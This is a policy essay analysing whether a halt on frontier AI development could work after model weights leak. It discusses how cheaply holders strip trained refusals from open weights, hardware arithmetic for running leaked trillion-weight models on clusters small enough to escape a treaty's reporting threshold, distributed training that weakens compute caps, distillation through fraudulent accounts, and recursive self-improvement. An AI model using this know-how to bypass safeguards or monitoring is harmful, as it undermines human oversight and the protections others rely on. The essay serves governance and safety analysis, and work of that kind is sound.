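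Copies of a model's weights also don't include the filters that the company runs alongside the model. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, its trillion-parameter model, on 29 October 2026. The Russian report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) says the company warned that the safeguards on its own service do not automatically carry over to copies run by others, who need to add their own. Mistral also concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

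Copies of the weights keep the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a holder can remove them cheaply. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers did this to open models for a few hundred dollars or less. Those models were much smaller than today's largest ones, so the price is probably higher now, though still tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in its own tests. Those tests measure the model as published, so they are weak evidence of how an altered copy would behave, and nobody has to test such a copy before using it.

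A developer can also leave a dangerous skill undertrained before release. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and that the published version solves 81% of the problems in one of its cyber tests, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version. Someone with the weights would have to train the model further to restore the missing skill, because removing its refusals would not be enough, but the gap is small by Moonshot's figures.

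## What can someone do with leaked weights and few chips?

A holder needs chips to restore a skill the developer left out or to add one the model never had. The second premise, that a holder can improve the model without the compliant actors, therefore depends partly on how many chips the holder has. Running a model with a trillion weights takes a dozen or two H100s, while training a larger successor takes thousands of them for months. Post-training falls in between, and published examples differ in cost by a factor of about 5,000.

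### Running the model

To run a model at a useful speed, the chips need to hold all of its weights in their fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so a top open model would need 13 H100s at Barnett's round figure of 1 terabyte. The MIRI draft would let someone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, and these have 1,280 gigabytes between them, enough to run a one-terabyte model.

The margin is small and depends on how many digits the file stores for each weight. The table shows the size of three open models divided by the memory of an H100.

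| Model and number format | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Memory left on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, two bytes per weight | 2,080 GB | 26 | Does not fit |
| Kimi K2.5, one byte | 1,040 GB | 13 | 240 GB |
| Kimi K2.5, half a byte | 520 GB | 7 | 760 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, one byte | 1,600 GB | 20 | Does not fit |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, half a byte | 800 GB | 10 | 480 GB |
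| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 GB | 20 | Does not fit |
| Kimi K3, 2.5 bits | 875 GB | 11 | 405 GB |

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek publishes most of V4-Pro's weights at half a byte each and the rest at one byte, so the file is closer to 0.8 terabytes than to 1.6.

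Moonshot's released file for Kimi K3 is 280 gigabytes too big for sixteen H100s, by Willison's figure for its size. But someone outside Moonshot has since released a more compressed version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which would take up about 875 gigabytes if every weight used 2.5 bits. The true size is probably somewhat larger, because compressed versions usually keep a few sensitive layers at higher precision. Its makers call it a first public showcase of their method. A holder would have to test how much ability the model loses under such heavy compression.

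A running model also needs working memory. For each conversation, it keeps a record of the text it has read so far, called the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. Sixteen H100s holding Kimi K2.5 at one byte per weight have 240 gigabytes left for these records. If each copy working on a long task took 10 gigabytes, 24 copies could work at once. Working memory therefore mostly limits how many copies a holder can run, and developers keep reducing the amount needed. For a conversation of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), DeepSeek V4-Pro needs a tenth of the working memory that DeepSeek-V3.2 did, according to the Chinese edition of the SemiAnalysis dashboard, *推理仪表板 / 模型*.

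Speed is less of an obstacle. All these models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many smaller networks. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion for the newer model. The chips have to store all the weights but calculate with only 3 or 4% of them for each token.

MIRI added the memory limit to the draft in 2026, after the limit on computing power, to hinder training spread over many small sites. The memory limit also determines which models people could run undeclared. If signatories cut the threshold to eight H100s, as Scher and colleagues would consider, the memory limit would be 640 gigabytes. Kimi K2.5 would then be too large at one byte per weight, but it would fit at half a byte, with little memory left for running it.

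Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. Calculations support this for models of about a trillion weights, and for larger ones if the holder accepts some loss of quality. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for the leading closed models, which a thief would most want, because the developers don't publish the models' sizes.

### Training a larger successor

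Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴. The times below are calculated from these figures.

| Cluster | Operations per year | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
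|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10²³ | 12 years | 40 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁵ | 68 days | 8 months | 16 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁷ | 16 hours | 2.3 days | 2 months |

The training times in the table all double in the 16-bit format, which many developers still use for at least part of their training. Sixteen H100s would then need 80 years to train GPT-4 and 2,000 years to train Grok 4.

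Even the longer times are underestimates. Training takes several times as much memory as running a model, because the chips must also store the corrections to each weight and a running history of those corrections. A trillion-weight model would not fit on sixteen H100s during training. Large clusters also lose time when chips break or wait for each other, so nobody would train Kimi K2.5 in 16 hours. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before the final run.

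Having the weights of an existing model doesn't shorten these times much. The holder can use the model to write training data or grade answers, which saves labour and perhaps some compute. The model can also serve as the teacher in distillation. Because the holder has the weights, the student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which are more informative than the finished text. But distillation usually goes from a large model to a smaller one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, works through an example with a 32-billion-weight teacher and a 14-billion-weight student. The student takes less compute to run, but it won't normally be better than the teacher.

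A successor is also only worth training if it beats the model the holder already has. Someone who stole a frontier model in 2026 would gain nothing from training another GPT-4, so the last column of the table is more relevant, and its figures may be too low.

### Post-training the model they have

The second premise therefore depends mostly on post-training. The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, or about 28,000 H100-hours at the speeds assumed above. Developers have reported the cost of some post-training runs.

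| Post-training run | Approximate FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent built on a 9-billion-weight model | 6 × 10²¹ | 5 days | 2 hours |
| Coding agent, 32 billion weights, one run | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 days | 4 hours |
| Reasoning, 32 billion weights, one run | 4 × 10²² | 29 days | 11 hours |
| Indian-language reasoning model | 1.9 × 10²³ | 139 days | 2 days |
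| DeepSeek-R1, starting from DeepSeek-V3 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 12 days |
| Composer 2, starting from Kimi K2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 35 years | 7 months |
| Composer 2.5, starting from Kimi K2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 66 years | 13 months |

The FLOP figures in the first four rows are estimated from reported chip-hours, assuming every chip was an H100 running at half its 8-bit peak. They are probably too high, because chips spend a lot of time waiting during reinforcement learning. The times for sixteen chips also ignore memory limits, and some of these runs need more memory than sixteen chips have.

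*Glasseek* (2026) describes the search agent, which its team made by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with 15 hours of fine-tuning on 16 chips and then 48 hours of reinforcement learning on 32 chips. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes the two runs with 32-billion-weight models, which used 256 H100s for 16 and 44 hours. Its team did each run six times with different settings. The six reasoning runs together used about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the draft's cap, although no single run exceeds it.

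*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown of computing time. The developers recorded about 53,000 hours on Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Two-thirds went to continued pre-training, which means training a finished model on more text, and about a third to fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning took 763 hours, or 1.4%. These figures leave out tests, discarded runs and experiments, so the whole project used more time than this.

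These examples involve small models or narrow aims. A frontier model is much larger, but its size adds fewer training operations than one might expect. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights per token, so training it should take roughly as many operations as training an ordinary 32-billion-weight model on the same amount of text. Memory is the harder problem. *What Broke & Why* finds that a single H100 can train a 32-billion-weight model only by compressing and freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The same method might just fit Kimi K2.5 onto sixteen H100s, since storing its weights at half a byte each leaves 760 gigabytes free. However, this method changes the model less than full training does, and progress would be slow.

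It is unclear whether such a run would achieve much. A model learns little from reinforcement learning if the tasks are so easy that it already succeeds at them, or so hard that it almost never earns a reward. *What Broke & Why* compares sets of coding tasks for a 14-billion-weight model and finds only one, with 4,578 tasks, where reinforcement learning reliably helps. Larger and harder sets with about 60,000 worked examples each are more useful for learning from a stronger teacher. On a demanding set of software tasks, a model of that size stops improving after about 1.5 billion tokens. Frontier weights would be more useful to a holder than these results suggest, partly because a stronger starting model should be able to learn from harder tasks. The holder would then need to find or make tasks hard enough to teach the model anything.

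DeepSeek-R1 is a bigger example. DeepSeek made it by post-training V3 to reason at length before answering. Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and V3 at 3 × 10²⁴. The difference suggests that post-training took on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten times the draft's cap, though subtracting two rounded numbers gives an imprecise estimate.

### What Cursor got out of Kimi K2.5

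The clearest test of the second premise so far comes from Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and by March Cursor had released Composer 2, a coding model built on it. Cursor first gave the model more pre-training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs in copies of the software environment its customers use. It later released Composer 2.5, starting again from the same Kimi K2.5 weights.

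| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reported by Anthropic | 80.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.5, reported by OpenAI | 77.8 | 82.7 |

The first benchmark consists of real software bugs in several programming languages and the second of tasks on a computer's command line. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model matches Claude Opus 4.7 on both but is well behind GPT-5.5 on the second. On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 61.3 against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain must come from training in the same environment as the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 is less than a point above the score Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5,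 though Moonshot may have given the model better tools than Cursor did. But an outside ranking is consistent with Cursor's results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts Composer 2.5 third on a coding-agent index by Artificial Analysis.

Several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, training should raise the average score but not the "best-of-K" score, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Cursor saw both scores rise throughout the training of Composer 2, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. This is one company's measurement of its own product, but if the result holds up, someone with a leaked model could use reinforcement learning to add abilities as well as draw out existing ones.

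Cursor needed far more than a few chips to build its Composer models on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) cites a Cursor employee, Lee Robinson, as saying that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from the base model and that Cursor did the rest. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into its own training. If both shares refer to operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about right, Cursor used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ on Composer 2.5. That is three to six times what Moonshot used to train the original, and between 170 and 330 times the draft's cap on post-training. This is better described as a second round of development than as an adjustment.

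Less training compute might have produced part of the gain. In an experiment on a much smaller Qwen model, Cursor gave three copies different amounts of extra pre-training, each a multiple of the one before, and then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned more from the extra text also did better after the reinforcement learning. If a large model behaves similarly, the first 10²³ operations would produce a noticeable share of the improvement, and a holder limited to that much compute would get a worthwhile gain, though the model would fall well short of Composer 2.5. None of the published cases tests this on a model with a trillion weights, and that measurement would do most to settle the second premise.

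Cursor is now training its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI instead of building on another company's weights, using ten times the total compute and a cluster with a million H100-equivalents. This suggests that Cursor expects a bigger gain from a new model than from a third round of post-training Kimi K2.5. It doesn't prove that further post-training would have brought little improvement, since companies also have commercial reasons to avoid depending on someone else's weights.

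### What better algorithms change

All the calculations so far hold training methods constant, but methods improve. The draft assumes they improve threefold a year, while Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold, a difference large enough to change the conclusion.

To match GPT-4 with one year of training, sixteen H100s would need methods 40 times as efficient as the ones OpenAI used. At the slow rate of progress, threefold a year, that takes about three and a half years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a date that has already passed. Matching Grok 4 on the same chips would take methods 1,000 times as efficient as those used to train it, which would arrive in late 2031 at the slow rate and in spring 2027 at the fast one. With 1,000 H100s, matching Grok 4 in a year would require only a sixteenfold improvement, which takes two and a half years at the slow rate and eight months at the fast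 one.

The fast rate is very unlikely to last. Over five years it would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of nearly 800 million, and sixteen H100s could then train a GPT-4 in under two seconds. The high estimates more likely describe short periods or particular kinds of task. Five years at the slow rate would bring the same run on those chips down to about 60 days, which is plausible and would still be a problem for a halt. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself, or about two years of average progress at once.

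A holder benefits only from methods it knows about. Many are already public. For example, Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes the model's training in detail, and the company has released some of the underlying software. All the dates above assume that progress continues as before, so they don't account for any change in how quickly new methods would reach a holder after the leading developers stopped.

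Better methods also help with post-training and running models, in ways the estimates don't directly measure. If a model half the size can do the same work, the holder needs half the memory to run it.

### Training across many small clusters

A holder without one big cluster might try to combine many small ones. Newer training methods let sites exchange data less often, so the links between them can be slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion weights this way, with sites on different continents. The largest of these has about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K2.5, and it is unclear whether the approach can keep up with the frontier. The paper warns that if the approach keeps scaling, authorities could within a decade lose the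 ability to spot frontier training by its physical footprint.

Splitting a training run across many small clusters doesn't reduce the computation it needs. Matching 1,000 H100s takes 63 clusters of sixteen, even if they lose nothing to slow connections. Matching 100,000 takes 6,250 clusters, with about $3 billion worth of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports on a simulation of such networks, in which the new limit on memory nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites by five, to tens of thousands. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so the exact figures deserve little weight. An operation of that size would be hard to hide even apart from its chips, partly because it would employ so many technicians.

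Post-training seems easier to spread across separate clusters than pre-training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, as the model attempts tasks. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it ran this inference in several clusters across the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the cluster updating the weights. After each update, the central cluster uploaded only the changes to ordinary cloud storage, where the other clusters downloaded them. The changes took up a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. The central cluster was still large, but a cap that relies on finding big, tightly linked clusters will catch less of a post-training run than of a pre-training run with the same number of operations.

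### Which holders can do what

A small group with sixteen H100s could run a leaked model of about a trillion weights and remove its refusals. It could also post-train small models freely. It might improve the large model in a narrow way over some weeks, such as by restoring part of a skill that the developer had held back, but this is the least certain of these possibilities. Training a stronger successor is out of its reach for years even if methods improve quickly, so the danger from such a group comes mostly from what the leaked model can already do.

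A company with a few thousand to ten thousand H100s is in a different position. With 10,000, it could do as much computation as Cursor put into Composer 2 in about three weeks, and as much as Cursor put into Composer 2.5 in less than six. It would also need more than chips. Cursor ran its practice tasks on hundreds of thousands of simulated computers per cluster and had years of data on how programmers work. A company in another field, or one without experienced staff, would get less from the same hardware. Still, judging by Composer, the second premise is true of a well-equipped company, at least in the one area it specialises in. An agreement like MIRI's would require the company to declare a cluster that big, so it would have to hide the cluster or be in a country that had not signed.

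A state that controls 100,000 H100s could do all of this and train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about two months, even without leaked weights. The weights would save it the time and expertise needed to catch up. The saving is largest for a state that has plenty of chips but whose own developers are well behind.

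## Does halting the leading developers slow the rest?

Advocates of a halt argue that it could still work after weights have spread. If trailing developers get much of their progress from the leaders, they will slow down when the leaders stop, even if no one enforces the halt against them. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese companies that trail American ones. The trailing companies could depend on the leaders' models, research and staff, and on the chips and money that the race attracts.

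### What a rival can take from a model it rents

A rival that rents a model doesn't have its weights, so it has to distil from the model's finished text, without the probabilities behind it. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, "synthetic data" would be a better name for this kind of distillation. The rival sends the rented model a large set of tasks and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce the answers. It can also use the rented model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, grade its own model's attempts, or create tasks for reinforcement learning.

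In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
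|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also published disclosures in 2026, which Toner (2026) lists in testimony to the US Senate. The White House followed with a memo in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

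The most detailed official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 8 September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. They also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

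The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they present no direct evidence of its involvement. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so they must mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also relied partly on the AI companies' own disclosures, so the advisory only partly corroborates Anthropic's account. Even so, it seems very likely that the campaigns took place on roughly the scale described, though this doesn't show how much the followers gained from them.

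### How much of the followers' progress this explains

The agencies believe that distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models and cut the cost of research and computing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. None of the accounts of the advisory quantifies either effect. Anthropic says its Chinese rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in that conclusion, both as a competitor and because it wants tighter export controls on chips.

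The most careful estimate of how far distillation can make up for a shortage of compute is in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It considers a tenfold disadvantage, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, the smaller model scored 62% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against 72% for R1. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 34%. From a few such comparisons, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute "several times" without closing it.

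There is enough data for this to be plausible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a fully open American model, came to 20 billion tokens. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make at most about 4 billion tokens, and Interconnects considers their effect negligible.

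Several people who train models think that outsiders overrate distillation. Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Training on a rival's text mostly helps the student succeed at some tasks early on, so that it has something to build on. Even this is optional, since DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a base model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. If Chinese developers lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American developers already pay theirs. Beren's own company, Zyphra, distils from other models because it is cheaper than managing people.

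Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, reaches a similar view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process, most useful when a developer enters a field where it has no data of its own. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped Kimi K3, but the agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5. Both could be right if Moonshot added the data near the end of training, when it would have made little difference.

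Developers now do much of their distillation in-house. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the teacher models in this year's technical reports are usually copies of the developer's own model, each trained further in one subject. DeepSeek made V4 by combining several such specialists into one student model. Distillation between American and Chinese companies also runs in both directions. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

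The sceptics have interests too, since some of them distil or build open models themselves. But they explain the mechanics in specific terms, while the agencies make only a general claim about distillation's importance. The two views are also closer than they look. A developer that saves threefold on compute through distillation makes that saving once for each new model. If its compute and its methods each improved threefold a year, losing the saving would set it back by about six months, after which it would continue at its old pace. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that an end to distillation would be "a temporary setback for some labs". Independent companies would suffer most, and large technology companies with plenty of their own data would suffer less.

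A halt might not cause even that setback immediately. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so the leaders' best released models would remain on sale, and followers could keep learning from them as long as they were behind. Governments could add restrictions on access, and the September advisory recommends that companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. Interconnects doubts that any company could prevent distillation entirely while selling access to the public.

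### Research, staff and chips

Followers also learn from what the leaders discover. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, sometimes using several times less compute. In both cases the inventor had published few details. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning that something works, because other developers then know where to focus their effort.

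A halt would end such demonstrations. Epoch AI says that many of the most important advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from developers with a lot of compute, partly because testing ideas at scale is expensive. Followers would have to find the next major advance themselves, as they sometimes have. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's president told the World Economic Forum that the company's lack of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". Still, followers would probably lose more from an end to the leaders' discoveries than from an end to distillation, because the first loss would recur every year.

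Without measures to prevent it, a halt could speed up the followers by sending them experienced staff who know what the leaders tried and which attempts failed. At present the leaders attract researchers. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States. A halt would end much of the work that those salaries pay for. MIRI acknowledges that projects in countries outside an agreement would gain a lot if even a few leading researchers moved there. Its draft agreement would make it illegal to assist banned research anywhere, and MIRI also proposes paid positions in safer fields for people who lose their jobs.

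A halt's effect on followers' access to chips and capital depends on who joins it. Spending on AI pays for the factories and new chip designs that followers also rely on, so a halt should slow the development of both. But leaders who stop training need fewer chips, and chipmakers will look for other buyers. Investors may also move their money to a follower if they expect it to take the lead. A one-sided halt without export controls could therefore leave followers with more compute than before.

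An agreement that included both the United States and China could prevent this. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. MIRI argues that no country outside such a coalition could make state-of-the-art chips, and that the chips it already had would wear out. If China stayed out, it could rely on its own chip industry, which is behind but improving. Epoch AI considers compute the main factor in who can compete at the frontier, so access to chips probably matters more than the other channels.

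### The catch-up sum

These channels determine how fast a follower progresses once the leaders have stopped. If a follower is L months of progress behind, at the old frontier pace, and now moves at a fraction s of that pace, it reaches the level where the leaders stopped after L/s months. The table gives this time for gaps of four months, six months (closer to recent measurements) and zero.

| Follower's pace (s) | L = 4 | L = 6 | L = 0, after a leak of the frontier model |
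|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | 4 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Half (0.5) | 8 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Quarter (0.25) | 16 months | 24 months | 0 |

Nobody has measured s, the follower's pace after a halt as a fraction of its earlier pace, but one can calculate what a given value would require. Suppose a follower has kept pace with the frontier because its compute and its methods each improve threefold a year, so that each accounts for half its progress. If half of its new methods came from the leaders, losing them would slow it to three-quarters of its old pace. If all of them did, it would slow to half. Slowing it to a quarter would also require limiting the growth of its compute to about 1.7-fold a year. On these assumptions, a halt that acts only by cutting off ideas can at most halve a follower's pace, and slowing it further requires control of chips. If staff and chips moved to the follower,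 s could be above 1.

A single value of s is also a simplification. While the follower is catching up, it can still distil from the leaders' existing models and reproduce techniques it knows work, so its pace may stay close to 1. It would slow down mostly after it has caught up. For example, a follower four months behind might close the gap at full pace and then need six months' worth of further progress to build something dangerous. At half pace, that progress would take 12 months, for a total of 16. A leak of the frontier model would remove the first four months, cutting the total to 12.

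Whether a halt still helps depends on which models are dangerous. If the halted models are dangerous in the wrong hands, only the first stage matters, and a low s gives no protection once the weights have leaked. If the danger lies in much more capable models, most of the delay comes from the second stage, and a halt could still gain time because the followers depend on the leaders. Training times for small clusters suggest that a holder of the weights with few chips could take far longer than 12 months.

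### When only one side stops

Opponents argue that one-sided pauses give the lead to less careful developers. In a 2023 debate, when GPT-4 was the strongest model, they predicted that AI work would move to countries with looser rules, that the least cautious researchers would move with it, and that progress there would limit how long the pause could last. They assumed that AI outside the pause would keep improving at a steady but "somewhat reduced pace", which corresponds to an s slightly below 1. At that pace, a six-month lead would last seven or eight months.

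Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the catch-up sum, this makes a pause conditional on a large L.

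The argument is very strong against a halt by one company alone. Anthropic's nearest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are at most a few months away and have the chips and staff to continue without it. For them L is close to zero and s is close to 1. If all American developers stopped together, the nearest followers would be about half a year behind and would lose a source of ideas, so the argument is weaker but still has force. Even MIRI, which wants a halt, writes that one by the leading country alone is "most likely insufficient", because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The argument is weakest against a halt that includes the United States, China and the countries that make chips, because anyone left outside would have little compute.

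The length of the halt matters as much as s does. Someone who wants a year to prepare could accept a one-sided national halt if s were around a half, since a six-month lead would then last 12 months, compared with six at full pace. A halt meant to last decades fails at any of these values if the followers are free to keep developing, because even at a quarter of the old pace they would close a six-month gap in two years.

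The opponents' argument also depends on the followers being less careful than the leaders. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, but it reports no tests of this. Governments outside the halt could impose their own safety rules. Losing the lead to them would then still be a strategic disadvantage, but it would be a weaker reason to think that the pause had made AI more dangerous.

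A leak before the halt strengthens the case against halting, because a well-equipped follower that gets the frontier model no longer has to catch up. Even a brief halt would leave the leaders without a lead unless the follower was slow to improve the model on its own. The follower would no longer get new ideas from the leaders, but it could use the frontier model for AI research.

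## Could a holder of leaked weights reach a fast takeoff during a halt?

A holder could use its frontier model to build a better one, use that model to build the next, and so on. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rest on this loop, often called recursive self-improvement. The third premise, that a holder's improvements can reach dangerous capability, is most worrying if the loop can run on the holder's own chips. With present models, a small group could not run it fast enough to matter. A state with 100,000 H100s could run more AI researchers than Anthropic does, but it could not run nearly as many experiments, and nobody knows how much that would slow the loop.

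### How the loop works

Each round of the loop has four steps.

1. Copies of the model suggest changes to training methods, write the code to try them and interpret the results.
2. They test the changes by training models, usually much smaller than the frontier model.
3. The holder trains a successor, or post-trains the model it already has, using the changes that worked.
4. Copies of the new model take over the research. They may be better at it, or cheaper to run, so that more of them fit on the same chips.

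Running copies of the leaked model is inference and takes relatively few chips, while experiments take the most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. In those proportions, developing a model whose final training run takes two months on 100,000 H100s would occupy those chips for 20 months, 18 of them for experiments.

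Some improvements need very few chips. A holder can read published research, give its agents better tools, or rewrite the software that serves the model so that each chip handles more agents. These gains run out, though. For example, if the software already reaches half of a chip's maximum performance, perfecting it can at most double the number of agents.

The loop speeds up by itself only if each improvement leads to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product of three numbers, which can be written as r × e × c > 1.

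- r is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- e is the proportion by which research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- c is the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. They put it at 6.5, which means that a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points.

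The condition therefore holds if e is above about 0.15, that is, if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. It assumes that the number of human researchers and computing power stay fixed, so it is a better description of a holder whose supply of new chips has stopped than of a leading company that keeps buying them.

### How many AI researchers a holder could run

DeepSeek's published figures for one day in February 2025 give a rough idea of how many agents a chip can serve. About 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, produced 168 billion tokens, or about 1,070 per chip per second. Each user received about 21 tokens a second, so a chip served about 50 users at once. But the average conversation was about 5,000 tokens long, and an agent that works on a research problem for hours might keep 100,000 tokens in memory. If memory is the limit, a chip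 could serve two or three of these agents. The memory estimate for Kimi K2.5 is lower, at 24 agents on sixteen H100s, or 1.5 per chip, and the table uses that figure.

| Cluster | Agents if every chip runs them | Compared with Anthropic's 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 24 | One for every 1,250 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1,500 | One for every 20 |
| 100,000 H100s | 150,000 | Five times as many |

The comparison comes from The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's models may need more or less memory than Kimi K2.5, so the table could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. Newer chips are also better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that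 capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

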